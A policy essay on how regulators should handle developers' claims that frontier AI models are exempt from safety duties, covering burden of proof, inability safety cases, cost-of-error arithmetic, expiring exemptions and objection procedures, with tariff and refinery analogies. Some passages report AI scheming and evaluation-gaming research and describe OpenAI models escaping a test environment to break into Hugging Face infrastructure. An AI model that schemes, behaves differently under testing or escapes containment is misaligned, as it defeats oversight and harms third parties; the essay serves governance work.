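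In the EU, a provider claiming that a model above the compute threshold "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. If the provider cannot demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of producing evidence on the provider. A provider that disputes the presumption about its model's capabilities must "manifestly" call it into question, so a close case presumably fails.

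That seems stricter than reasonable assurance, but the provider may have something easier to prove. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is well behind the best ones, without having to show that it is harmless. As the best models improve, a model that once counted as high-impact may no longer do so.

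Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House by Representative Jay Obernolte, licensed private assessors would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The test is for developers the bill would cover, but a legislature could also use it to decide exemptions.

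A developer could pass such a test without showing that its model was harmless. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of $100 million, so it would pass if its expected benefits exceeded that. The definition does not specify how to value a death or whether a company's profits count as a benefit. The test would also permit more risk from a more useful model, which may be sensible, but the people who bear the risk are often not the ones who benefit.

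### Evidence that a model is harmless

A developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. The safety case that best fits an exemption is an inability argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) frames this as a claim that the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used".

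To make this argument, Harrow would have to go through several steps:

1. Define the harm, for example an attack with a chemical weapon that kills more than 50 people.
2. Identify the abilities that a model would need in order to contribute materially to that harm.
3. Choose tasks that require those abilities but are safe to run, since nobody can test the real thing.
4. Show that the model fails the tasks even when skilled testers try hard to make it succeed.
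5. Show that the result also holds for the model as people will actually use it, with whatever tools and further training they add.

A comparison with a weaker model can replace some of this work. If Harrow's model does worse at chemistry than a model that has been public for two years without apparent harm, it probably adds little danger. SB 1047 allowed this comparison before training. It takes little effort, but two models with the same average score can differ greatly in a particular skill.

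Evidence that a model has safeguards is different from evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose Harrow's model can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* groups refusal training with inability because both are internal to the model. An exemption decision needs to separate them, because someone could remove the refusals with a little further training, and an exempt developer might have no duty to maintain them. The European Commission's guidelines accordingly say that existing or planned mitigations are not suitable grounds for releasing a model from the systemic-risk category.

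This is a problem for claimants, because some safety researchers are moving away from inability arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists objections to a safety case that inherited an inability argument and added controls on the model. It concludes that many of the objections would be fatal to the inability argument alone but matter less when the case relies on controls, and that there is a strong case for dropping the inability argument. A developer seeking an exemption cannot easily drop it, because if its model is safe only because of controls, that is a reason to keep the duty to maintain them.

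### What tests leave open

Google DeepMind published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that such harm would require two abilities, one of them stealth comparable to that of the most skilled humans. The model had done poorly on tests of both.

Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, considered how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked them in real use. An exemption would depend on the broader claim.

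They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, so they do not refute an argument about covert action, but they show that a single change can do great damage if it gets past ordinary checks. A model that fails every test can still be dangerous if the developer tested for the wrong ability.

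Barrett and colleagues judged Google DeepMind's safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, though it was unclear whether the company had used it for one. Some of their complaints may be harsh for a research paper but would be fair for an exemption claim. For example, the safety case did not define severe harm or specify whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory it might have when in use.

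A model may also fail a task because of the testers' methods. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different ways of prompting, steering or fine-tuning a model can reveal different fractions of what it can do. And a model may act differently in tests than in ordinary use.

Later modification is even harder to test for. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes behaviors already within a model's reach more likely from training that extends that reach. Testers can look for latent abilities by fine-tuning the model themselves, but they cannot find an ability that somebody will later create with data that does not exist yet.

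The law can limit which later changes to a model the original developer must foresee. Under SB 1047, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original compute no longer counted as a derivative of the original. In the EU, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change takes more than a third of the original compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These limits still leave the original developer responsible for many changes, because changes that use far less compute can remove safeguards or add skills.

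Developers sometimes allow for later improvement with a safety buffer, acting as if the model were somewhat more capable than its tests suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 25 percent for explaining how it accounts for improvements after training. In the framework, the company mentioned a buffer and said it might test more often if progress was fast, but did not explain how it would choose the buffer's size.

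Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that tests of a model's outputs can show that a capability is present and are often enough to establish narrow limits on capability. But they argue that such tests cannot verify that a hidden property is absent or that a model's catastrophic capabilities are bounded. How testable Harrow's claim is therefore depends on its wording. "The model gives novices no useful help with these 40 laboratory tasks" is testable, but "The model cannot help anyone build a weapon" is much less so.

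They propose adding evidence from inside the model. A developer would train a simple classifier to read the model's internal activity, disable particular components to see whether the behavior changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the pass marks in advance, and an outside verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment and publish the result whether the model passes or fails. However, their example is a claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Better evidence of refusal would be useful to a regulated developer, but it would not establish that the model is unable to help, which an exemption requires. They concede that parts of the method are not yet practical for the largest models.

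### The cost of each mistake

If no test can settle the matter, whoever decides has to choose how much doubt to accept. That depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as an invented example shows.

Suppose developers make 100 claims for exemption, of which 90 are true and 10 are false. The decider catches 8 of the false claims and wrongly refuses 9 of the true ones. It grants the other 83 claims, 81 rightly and 2 wrongly, so 2.4 percent of the exemptions are wrongful.

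Now suppose that a wrongful refusal costs $5 million in unnecessary compliance and delay, and that a wrongful exemption has an expected cost of $1 billion, for instance because it creates a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster. Let q be the chance that a claim is false, R the cost of a wrongful refusal and E the expected cost of a wrongful exemption. Granting the claim has an expected cost of q × E, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × R. The decider should grant it only if

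q < R / (R + E) = 5 / 1,005, or about 0.5 percent.

The average exemption in the example has a 2.4 percent chance of being wrongful, which is nearly five times the acceptable risk. The 2 wrongful exemptions cost $2 billion, and the 9 wrongful refusals cost $45 million. If the decider had refused all 100 claims, the 90 wrongful refusals would have cost only $450 million. Having no exemption would therefore be better than having this decider, unless the decider could pick out the strongest claims and grant only those.

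The decider would have to catch about 96 percent of the false claims to meet the 0.5 percent limit while still granting 81 true ones. If stricter testing also led it to refuse half of the true claims, it would need to catch about 98 percent of the false ones, because fewer rightful exemptions would remain to justify the risk from the wrongful ones.

The answer depends heavily on the costs. In this table, the decider still grants 81 of the 90 true claims:

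| Cost of a wrongful refusal | Expected cost of a wrongful exemption | Highest acceptable chance that a claim is false | Share of false claims the decider must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $100 million | 4.8% | about 60% |
| $5 million | $1 billion | 0.5% | about 96% |
| $5 million | $10 billion | 0.05% | about 99.6% |
| $50 million | $1 billion | 4.8% | about 60% |

Only the relative harm of the two errors matters. The original decider, which catches 80 percent, does more good than harm if a wrongful exemption is less than about 40 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. That may well be true in a dispute over a university's research exclusion, but it probably isn't for a claim that a frontier model cannot help build weapons.

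The share of developers' claims that are false also matters. If only 1 claim in 100 were false, the same decider would wrongly grant exemptions about 0.2 percent of the time, below the limit. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, reported that tens of models could exceed the EU's compute threshold within months. If many of them are ordinary by current standards, more rebuttals may be true than when the threshold caught only the leading models. But an exemption that is easy to get will attract more false claims.

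The example also shows how strong the evidence has to be. If 10 percent of all claims are false, reducing that to 0.5 percent of accepted claims takes a test that harmless models pass about 22 times as often as dangerous ones. The decider in the example accepts 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, a ratio of only 4.5. Barrett and colleagues declined to put such numbers on Google DeepMind's evidence, because the estimates would be highly subjective and the tests overlapped. But they called the evidence weak, so it seems unlikely to meet this standard.

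SB 1047's definition of reasonable assurance might even have ruled out such a standard. A limit of 0.5 percent means being 99.5 percent sure, which a developer could plausibly call "practical certainty", and the bill said reasonable assurance did not require practical certainty. Legislators rarely put a number on a standard of proof, partly because any number looks arbitrary. But when the wording is vague, each decider has to choose a number, and their choices may differ widely.

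### What applies while a claim is pending

The law must specify whether safety duties apply while a provider waits for a ruling on its exemption. In the EU, they do. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider, according to the European Commission's FAQ. SB 1047's exemption, by contrast, required no ruling.

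The default affects how each side behaves. Suppose the duties cost Harrow $20,000 a day and a ruling takes 90 days, about as long as Barrett and colleagues spent on their review. If filing a claim suspends the duties, Harrow saves $1.8 million even if the claim is certain to fail. Harrow then has a strong incentive to submit an incomplete file, answer questions slowly and appeal. If the duties continue, Harrow loses the same $1.8 million even if its claim is valid, so it will want to submit good evidence early.

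If the requirements apply until the decider rules, however, the decider has less reason to hurry. Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission but sets no deadline for the Commission to rule on their arguments. A slow decider can make an exemption nearly worthless without refusing it, especially where the main duty is a one-time assessment before release, because the developer will have done the work by the time the ruling comes.

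A deadline helps only if missing it has consequences. If the claim then succeeds automatically, an understaffed regulator will exempt models it has not examined. If the claim fails automatically, the regulator can refuse difficult claims by ignoring them. One compromise would be to suspend paperwork requirements after the deadline but keep the duties that prevent irreversible harm, such as protecting the model's weights from theft.

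Under the emergency orders in the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, a developer would have to comply while the matter was pending, but the government would bear the burden of proof. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. An exemption procedure could similarly keep the duties in force for a fixed period and then require the decider to give reasons for any extension.

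### Exemptions that expire

An exemption that was correct when granted can be wrong a few months later. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what observations would invalidate it. They note that an inability argument depends on a system lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to add because they make products more useful.

The simplest solution is an expiry date. Suppose there is a 0.2 percent chance that Harrow's claim is false when it gets its exemption, and new tools and techniques raise that chance by 0.05 percentage points a month. If the limit is 0.5 percent, the exemption should last six months. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the monthly increase precisely, but whoever grants an exemption with no end date is in effect assuming that the increase is zero.

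Another approach is to require a new ruling when something changes. In the EU, a provider whose arguments succeeded must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse it. This avoids retesting an unchanged model, but it relies on the provider to report the change. It may also miss developments outside the company, such as a new method that gets more ability out of every existing model.

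The FRONTIER bill would combine the two approaches by having private assessors report at least every six months, and within seven days of finding that an earlier favorable conclusion no longer held. SB 1047's exemption had no fixed expiry date, though developers were to re-evaluate their models' capabilities periodically.

Retesting also requires proof that the tested model is the one customers use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running tests in secure hardware that can confirm the code and weights match those in deployment, but adds that this would not improve the tests. An exemption's expiry date also does little once the weights are public, so the decider would have to judge at the start how people might modify the model over several years. That is a reason to require stronger evidence or to refuse the exemption.

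Whether an exemption expires also affects who bears the burden of proof. If it lasts until somebody withdraws it, the decider usually has to show that something has changed. If it lapses after six months, the developer must prove its claim again.

### Should the developer bear the burden?

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it can produce the evidence more easily than anyone else. This burden also means that doubtful cases go against the developer, as they should if a wrongful exemption does far more harm than a wrongful refusal.

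The EU applies this reasoning only above its compute threshold. Below it, the Commission must make the case for adding a model to the systemic-risk category. Once a model is added, the burden is on the provider, which must wait at least six months and then offer "objective, detailed and new reasons" for a reassessment. This arrangement seems reasonable if the threshold is a fairly good guide to risk, but less so if it is out of date.

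A developer cannot prove that its model will never help anyone cause a disaster, as critics may object, but a standard of proof can fall short of certainty. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept evidence that a failure is sufficiently unlikely. Seth and Sankarapu answer that those industries understand their failure modes better, and that physics or chemistry limits how their products behave. This makes the comparison weaker for AI, but it doesn't follow that the burden should move to the regulator, which would have to prove a danger using evidence the developer holds. A developer can also narrow its claim to particular harms, tools and users. If it cannot do so because it plans to release the weights to everyone, it may be unable to earn the exemption.

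That result is less harsh than it sounds, because a developer that loses its claim in the EU can still sell its model if it meets the ordinary duties. The argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is weaker where losing would mean shutting a model down, which may be why the FRONTIER bill puts the burden for emergency orders on the government.

Another objection is that the cost falls more heavily on small companies. If preparing a claim costs $500,000, that is about 0.06 percent of Harrow's annual revenue but 5 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million. Few companies that small train frontier models from scratch, though some may cross a threshold by modifying another company's model. A public body could reduce their costs by providing standard tests, publishing results for reference models, or exempting a whole class of models at once. Lowering the standard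 of proof for small companies would be worse, because a dangerous model does just as much damage if a small company developed it.

The objection that the burden of proof delays innovation depends partly on which rules apply before the ruling. If a developer can release its model while complying with the ordinary duties, a slow ruling costs it money but need not delay the release. If complying with those duties delays the release, the cost can be large, and the decider should count it. In the invented example, raising the cost of a wrongful refusal from $5 million to $50 million raised the acceptable chance of a false claim from 0.5 to 4.8 percent. A developer that expects to lose that much from a delay therefore has a fair argument for a lower standard of proof, but it should have to support the figure with evidence because it has a reason to exaggerate.

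## Objection by other parties

Even if the developer bears the burden of proof, the decider may see only the evidence the developer chose to submit. Other parties can add to that evidence by filing an objection, which is a formal challenge to the developer's claim. For example, a rival might submit test results that contradict the developer's.

In a consultation, an authority invites comments on a rule or policy and need not act on them, whereas an objection concerns a particular claim and calls for a ruling. A whistleblower is an insider who passes on information, often secretly, and usually takes no further part. The EU has a separate channel for whistleblowers, which *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes as open to people with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors and shareholders. An objector needs no such connection. A lawsuit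 over an accident seeks compensation for harm already done, while an objection can keep a safety duty in force before anyone is hurt.

### What an objector needs

For objections to work, an objector needs:

1. Notice that a claim exists, which model it covers and which exemption it invokes.
2. Access to enough of the evidence to find a mistake in it.
3. Standing, meaning the legal right to take part. A law can give this right to everyone or only to those whom the exemption affects.
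4. A deadline that leaves time to run tests but lets the developer eventually rely on the answer.
5. A forum that must answer and give reasons.

Access to evidence is probably the hardest of these to provide. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had an interest in whether California's frontier law covered the internal model that was mainly responsible. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that public data is not enough to determine whether that model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the law's threshold. California's emergency agency cannot share incident reports with other developers, and the public gets only a yearly aggregate. So even a victim with its own records of the attack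 could not have contested a claim that the model was below the threshold.

### Who might object

| Possible objector | What it knows | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | How such models work, and what its own similar model can do | To burden a competitor, or to avoid being the only one burdened |
| Downstream user, such as a company that builds a product on the model | How the model behaves in that product | A safe and well-documented model, but also a cheap and steady supply |
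| People at risk | Mostly harms that have already happened | Protection |
| Researcher | Test methods, and results on models that are publicly available | Safety, publications, and sometimes a developer's funding |
| State attorney general | Consumer complaints, and whatever a subpoena turns up | To protect residents, and often to win the next election |
| Another government | Intelligence, and the results of its own testing | To protect its public, and sometimes its own companies |

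The people who together have the most to lose from a wrongful exemption are among the least likely to object. If an exemption exposes 10 million people to an expected loss of $5 each, the total is $50 million, but nobody will spend $200,000 on an objection to avoid losing $5. A rival that would gain $500,000 from a refusal might well spend the money, so most objections may come from businesses even if anyone can object.

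Downstream users may notice a fault in a model before anyone else does, but companies whose products depend on the model have little wish to antagonize their supplier.

### The openings in the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act has four procedures that resemble objection. The broadest, *Article 85*, lets any person or organization complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, even without a personal stake in the matter. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that public interest organizations can use the complaint tool run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models and some AI systems.

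The authority must take a complaint into account in its surveillance work, but it does not have to rule on it. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, observes that the Act's rights are more limited than those in the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Under the GDPR, a complainant who hears nothing from the authority for three months can go to court.

Article 85 would suit a challenge to a provider that declared its own system not to be high-risk. For example, a rejected job applicant who found a hiring tool in the EU register could complain that it does more than prepare files for a human recruiter. The article is poorly suited to claims about general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page, complaints to the AI Office must concern AI systems, and the tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties for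 models.

Article 89 of the EU AI Act lets downstream providers, meaning companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, complain about those duties. Only they may use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on July 31, 2026. A complainant must identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give reasons for its complaint. The Commission promises to give complainants a reference number and to tell them if a matter is outside its remit, but it sets no deadline for an answer.

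Neither channel lets anyone contest a rebuttal directly. Providers send their arguments to the European Commission, and Article 52 gives nobody else a right to see or answer them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the heaviest duties no longer apply, so a downstream company has no breach of those duties to complain about. A complaint could succeed against a provider that never notified the Commission, but outsiders would have trouble identifying one. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but outsiders cannot tell from it why a model is missing, just as they cannot tell why a developer is missing from the state lists of those that have filed.

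A qualified alert under Article 90 of the EU AI Act comes closer to an objection. A panel of independent scientists may alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The panel must state the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then investigate the model and designate it as a systemic-risk model, but does not have to do either.

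The panel has expertise that most complainants lack. The European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* page lists 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable 24-month terms. They have signed confidentiality declarations, which could make it easier to show them a developer's secrets. But unlike a party to a dispute, the panel has no right to be told that a claim is pending.

The fourth procedure is for governments. Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority allow a high-risk system onto its market before the system has completed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. The authority needs exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, and must inform the Commission and the other member states, which then have 15 days to object. If nobody objects, the Act treats the waiver as justified. If a member state objects,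 the Commission consults the parties and decides whether the waiver is justified. If it isn't, the authority must withdraw it.

On paper, this procedure is the best designed of the four because it requires notice, lets other parties object, sets a deadline, and requires a body to rule on objections. But the notice can leave out law enforcement's sensitive operational data, and 15 days is too short for a government to do much testing of its own.

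There is little experience with any of these procedures. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its enforcement powers over models began in August 2026. The Commission appointed the panel on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so the panel had no members to issue alerts for the first ten months of that year. The panel has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, mentions no qualified alert. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, so it is hard to tell how many it has received. Article 46 has probably had nothing to apply to, because the delayed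 high-risk rules are not yet in force.

The AI Office's first formal requests for information show how much notice matters. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on August 29, 2026, the office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Anyone can see that a public document is missing, but outsiders have no similar way to notice a claim that a provider sends privately to the Commission.

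### State attorneys general

Under US state frontier laws, the state attorney general can sue for a penalty to challenge a developer's view that it is exempt. Such a suit is formally an enforcement action, but it can serve as an objection because the court may have to decide whether the developer was below the threshold. In California, the Attorney General would have to prove that the company was a large frontier developer to win most penalties.

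An attorney general can demand documents that a rival or a researcher would never see. LawAI notes that California's Department of Justice already has general investigative powers, but recommends giving the state's emergency agency special powers to compel records and testimony about AI incidents. But no attorney general can investigate every company that has failed to file, so a case may still start with an outsider's tip.

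Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER bill describes a wider role for states. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive reports, including the results of developers' annual audits, and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer favored by its home state could therefore still face penalties sought by other states. But although states could help enforce the federal rules, the bill would stop them from imposing their own substantive duties, including stricter ones, on frontier developers in the areas it covers.

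The bill would let a federal official raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, which could exempt a whole group of developers at once. The states could comment on the proposed rule like anyone else, but once it took effect, they could not use their enforcement power against the developers it exempted.

### Objections to tariff exclusions

The United States relied on objections from domestic producers in a very large system of exemptions from steel and aluminum tariffs. In March 2018 the government imposed tariffs of 25 percent on many steel imports and 10 percent on many aluminum imports. A company could ask the Department of Commerce to exclude a product if American producers could not supply enough of it, at satisfactory quality, within about eight weeks. Commerce posted the requests online, and domestic producers had 30 days to object. From September 2018, the requester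 could rebut an objection and the objector could reply. The government ended these exclusions in February 2025.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied decisions up to November 2019. According to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020), Commerce denied 82 percent of the steel requests that drew an objection and 14 percent of those that did not. For aluminum, the figures were 47 and 7 percent.

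This comparison overstates the effect of an objection. Producers presumably objected more often when they actually made the product, and Commerce also denied many requests for errors such as a wrong tariff code. GAO's totals imply that at least 1,700 of the 11,329 steel denials that followed an objection were not based on domestic supply. Objecting probably still had a large effect, because Commerce concluded that a product was unavailable in the United States if nobody objected, and otherwise relied on the forms both sides had filed without verifying either side's figures.

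Five companies filed about 49 percent of the objections to steel requests, and five filed about 87 percent of the objections to aluminum requests. One successful objector was enough to defeat a request. When the importer Mirror Metals sued over the denial of its requests, the government told the U.S. Court of International Trade that at least one objector could meet the criteria for quality, quantity and timing.

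For *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General examined 115 tariff exclusion requests that had drawn objections. In 47 of them (41 percent), officials recommended denial although the objector had left out required information or given it incompletely. In 66, objectors said they had relevant confidential information but gave no public summary of it, so the requester could not answer it. In 67, officials did not record why they had concluded that domestic supply was sufficient.

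Some objectors did not deliver what they had promised. One request was denied because a producer said it could supply the product, but when the requester later asked for prices, the producer did not reply. Another requester provided emails in which the objector admitted that it could not meet the specifications for a steel pipe. Officials recommended denial anyway and did not record how they had resolved the contradiction. The department's policy barred staff, including its experts, from contacting either side for clarification.

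The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) examined more than 100 informal meetings and calls between officials and interested parties, and found no official record of what they discussed in any of them. The department changed a criterion for screening requests within days of hearing from one objector, apparently without telling the companies on the other side. It also reconsidered several approved requests at an objector's urging, although its rules allowed no appeals. The inspector general found no evidence that the department reversed any of those approvals.

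Requesters were not always reliable either. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023) found that importers used only a small proportion of the quantities Commerce approved, which suggests that many had asked for more than they needed.

The tariff system gave other parties public notice, the right to object, deadlines and a forum, but officials did little to find out who was telling the truth. An AI regulator that copied the procedure without paying for any testing could expect similar results. It might do worse, because a steel producer knew the disputed facts about its own factory, while a rival AI developer would be objecting to a claim about someone else's model.

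### Exemptions for small oil refineries

Biofuel producers had to fight exemptions with much less information. US law requires oil refiners to blend biofuels into their products or buy credits from companies that do. A refinery that processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for an exemption for "disproportionate economic hardship". Every exemption reduces demand for biofuel, so its producers have a motive to object. But the EPA treated refineries' petitions as confidential and did not invite objections, so the producers could only sue after the EPA had granted an exemption, and only if they heard about it.

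In 2018 the Renewable Fuels Association and three other groups challenged exemptions for three refineries. They had learned of the exemptions largely from press reports and company filings. A federal appeals court ruled for them in 2020 on several grounds. One was that the law allowed only an "extension" of an exemption, which a refinery could not get if its earlier exemption had lapsed. In *HollyFrontier v. Renewable Fuels Association* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling 6–3, holding that a refinery could get an extension even after a lapse.

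The producers had lost their best-known argument, but the Supreme Court had not reviewed the others. The appeals court had accepted one of these, that the hardship must come from the biofuel requirement itself. Under President Biden, the EPA adopted that view and reasoned that no refinery suffers such hardship, because refineries pass the cost of credits on to their customers. In 2022 it denied 105 petitions, including 31 that it had granted under President Trump. But it did not make those 31 refineries buy the credits they had been excused from buying, so the denials came too late to restore the demand that the producers had lost.

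The refineries then sued, and biofuel groups joined the cases on the EPA's side. In *EPA v. Calumet Shreveport Refining* (2025), the Supreme Court decided only which court should hear such disputes. It chose the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., because the EPA had based its denials on reasoning that applied nationwide. That should help objectors with small budgets, who would otherwise have to take part in similar cases around the country, but it also means one court can rule against them for the whole country. The Washington court had already thrown out most of the denials in 2024.

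Each change of administration changed the results much more than the lawsuits did. The EPA granted about half of the petitions for 2013 to 2015, most of which it decided under President Obama. Under President Trump, it granted 35 of the 37 petitions for 2017. Under President Biden, it granted none of the 105 petitions it decided in April and June 2022. In August 2025, with President Trump back in office, it ruled on 175 petitions, granting 63 in full and 77 in part.

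The refineries' economic position cannot have changed that much. The law left "hardship" vague, and each administration read it in line with its own policy. Objectors could make the EPA defend its reasoning in court but couldn't make it apply a stable standard. An AI law that exempts models posing no "significant" risk could have the same problem. The comparison fails in one respect, because a lost sale of ethanol hurts identifiable producers who have a trade association, while the risk from a wrongly exempted model may fall on people who don't know they bear it.

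### Do rivals make good challengers?

The argument for relying on rivals is that they know enough to spot a false claim and have a motive to expose it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) sets out when this should work. Even a decision-maker who does not know what to ask can reach the right answer by listening to biased parties, if those parties can hide facts but cannot lie successfully, hold the relevant information between them, and have interests that conflict enough for one to gain by revealing what another conceals. Any of these conditions may fail among AI developers.

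The tariff objections show why a decider should watch for lying. A rival gains when a decider refuses a claim, whether the claim was true or false, so its objection alone may be weak evidence that the claim is false. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are false, and that rivals object to 9 of the false claims and 54 of the true ones. An objection then raises the chance that a claim is false from 10 percent to only about 14 percent (9 of 63). If nobody objects, the chance falls to about 3 percent (1 of 37). That is still more than five times the 0.5 percent limit in the earlier example, so granting every unopposed claim would be a serious mistake, even though most of those claims are true.

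An objection can also benefit a rival by delaying the decision. In a later report, GAO found that Commerce took an average of 143 days to decide tariff requests with objections and about 45 days to decide those without. The objections may not have caused the whole difference, since contested requests may have been harder to decide anyway. But if a developer must comply until it gets a ruling, a rival can raise the developer's costs just by making the case more complicated.

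If only Harrow wants an exemption, its competitors have a reason to object. If five companies all expect to claim it, each may let the others' claims pass so that they will do the same in return. They would not need an agreement to do this, because each can see that a lenient ruling for a competitor will be a useful precedent for itself. In the fuel case, ethanol and farm groups sued over the exemptions, but other refiners did not. AI companies might stay silent because they all want weak rules, so a regulator could be wrong to take their silence as a sign of safety.

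Rivals also know less than the argument requires. They understand the technology and can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see the training data or the tests that the developer left out of its file. Their best evidence may come from a similar model of their own. If a rival trained a model of the same size on similar data and found that it could help with nerve agents, Harrow's claim would look doubtful. But to present this evidence, the rival would have to reveal its methods and admit that its own model is dangerous.

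In 2025 two rival developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. This shows that rivals can test each other's models, but they might behave differently in a dispute, since both companies had agreed to these tests and neither had an exemption at stake.

### Confidential review, public advocates and costs

Other parties could object to an exemption even when the evidence includes trade secrets, because lawyers already have ways to contest evidence that their clients may not see. In US antidumping cases, which concern imports sold at unfairly low prices, one company's lawyers can read a competitor's confidential data under an order that forbids them to pass it on. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar proposal for AI. Under draft rules published in October 2026, companies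 under investigation by the European Commission would see the file on their AI systems only through outside advisers. The draft is for companies defending themselves, but a law could give an objector's advisers access on the same terms.

A lawyer can spot a missing document, but only a specialist can see that the testers of a biological model gave up too early. Few people have that skill, and many of them work for AI companies or hope to. An adviser who reads Harrow's file and joins a competitor a year later will still remember what was in it, so the order would also have to restrict advisers' later employment.

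Some evidence is too dangerous to give even to a trusted adviser without extra restrictions. A full record of how testers got a model to explain a weapon might help someone build one. In some national security cases, British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who argue for a person who may not see the secret evidence. After reading the evidence, they generally may not discuss the case with that person. In an AI case, this rule would prevent the adviser from asking the objecting scientist what an odd result means, which may be the most useful question. For technical disputes, it might be better for the objector to write a test in advance and for a cleared laboratory to run it and report the score without the model's answers.

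A public advocate would address both collusion and the lack of objectors who represent the broad public interest. California's public advocate for utilities argues for customers when power companies ask to raise their rates. An advocate for AI safety could receive every exemption claim, test the model and argue against the exemption where the evidence is weak, even if no company had objected. The EU's scientific panel has the expertise for this but no duty to contest claims. An advocate would need a budget that developers could not influence. It would also need the freedom to concede good claims, because if it opposed every claim, its objections would be no more informative to the decider than a hostile rival's.

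Making objectors pay for baseless objections would discourage delay, but it could also deter researchers from raising legitimate concerns. A $300,000 bill is a minor expense for a large AI company but would ruin most researchers. The law could limit cost orders to objectors with a commercial interest, as long as all objectors had to disclose their funding, so that a rival could not secretly pay a small institute to object on its behalf. An objection should also not count as baseless just because it failed, since it may have identified a real gap in the evidence that the developer then filled.

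The inspector general recommended cheaper remedies for the tariff system: requiring objectors with confidential information to publish a summary of it, having officials write down the reasons for their conclusions, and making sure experts can get the information they need. The part of the department that made the final decisions broadly agreed to the changes asked of it, but the part that judged domestic supply accepted only two of the four recommendations it received.

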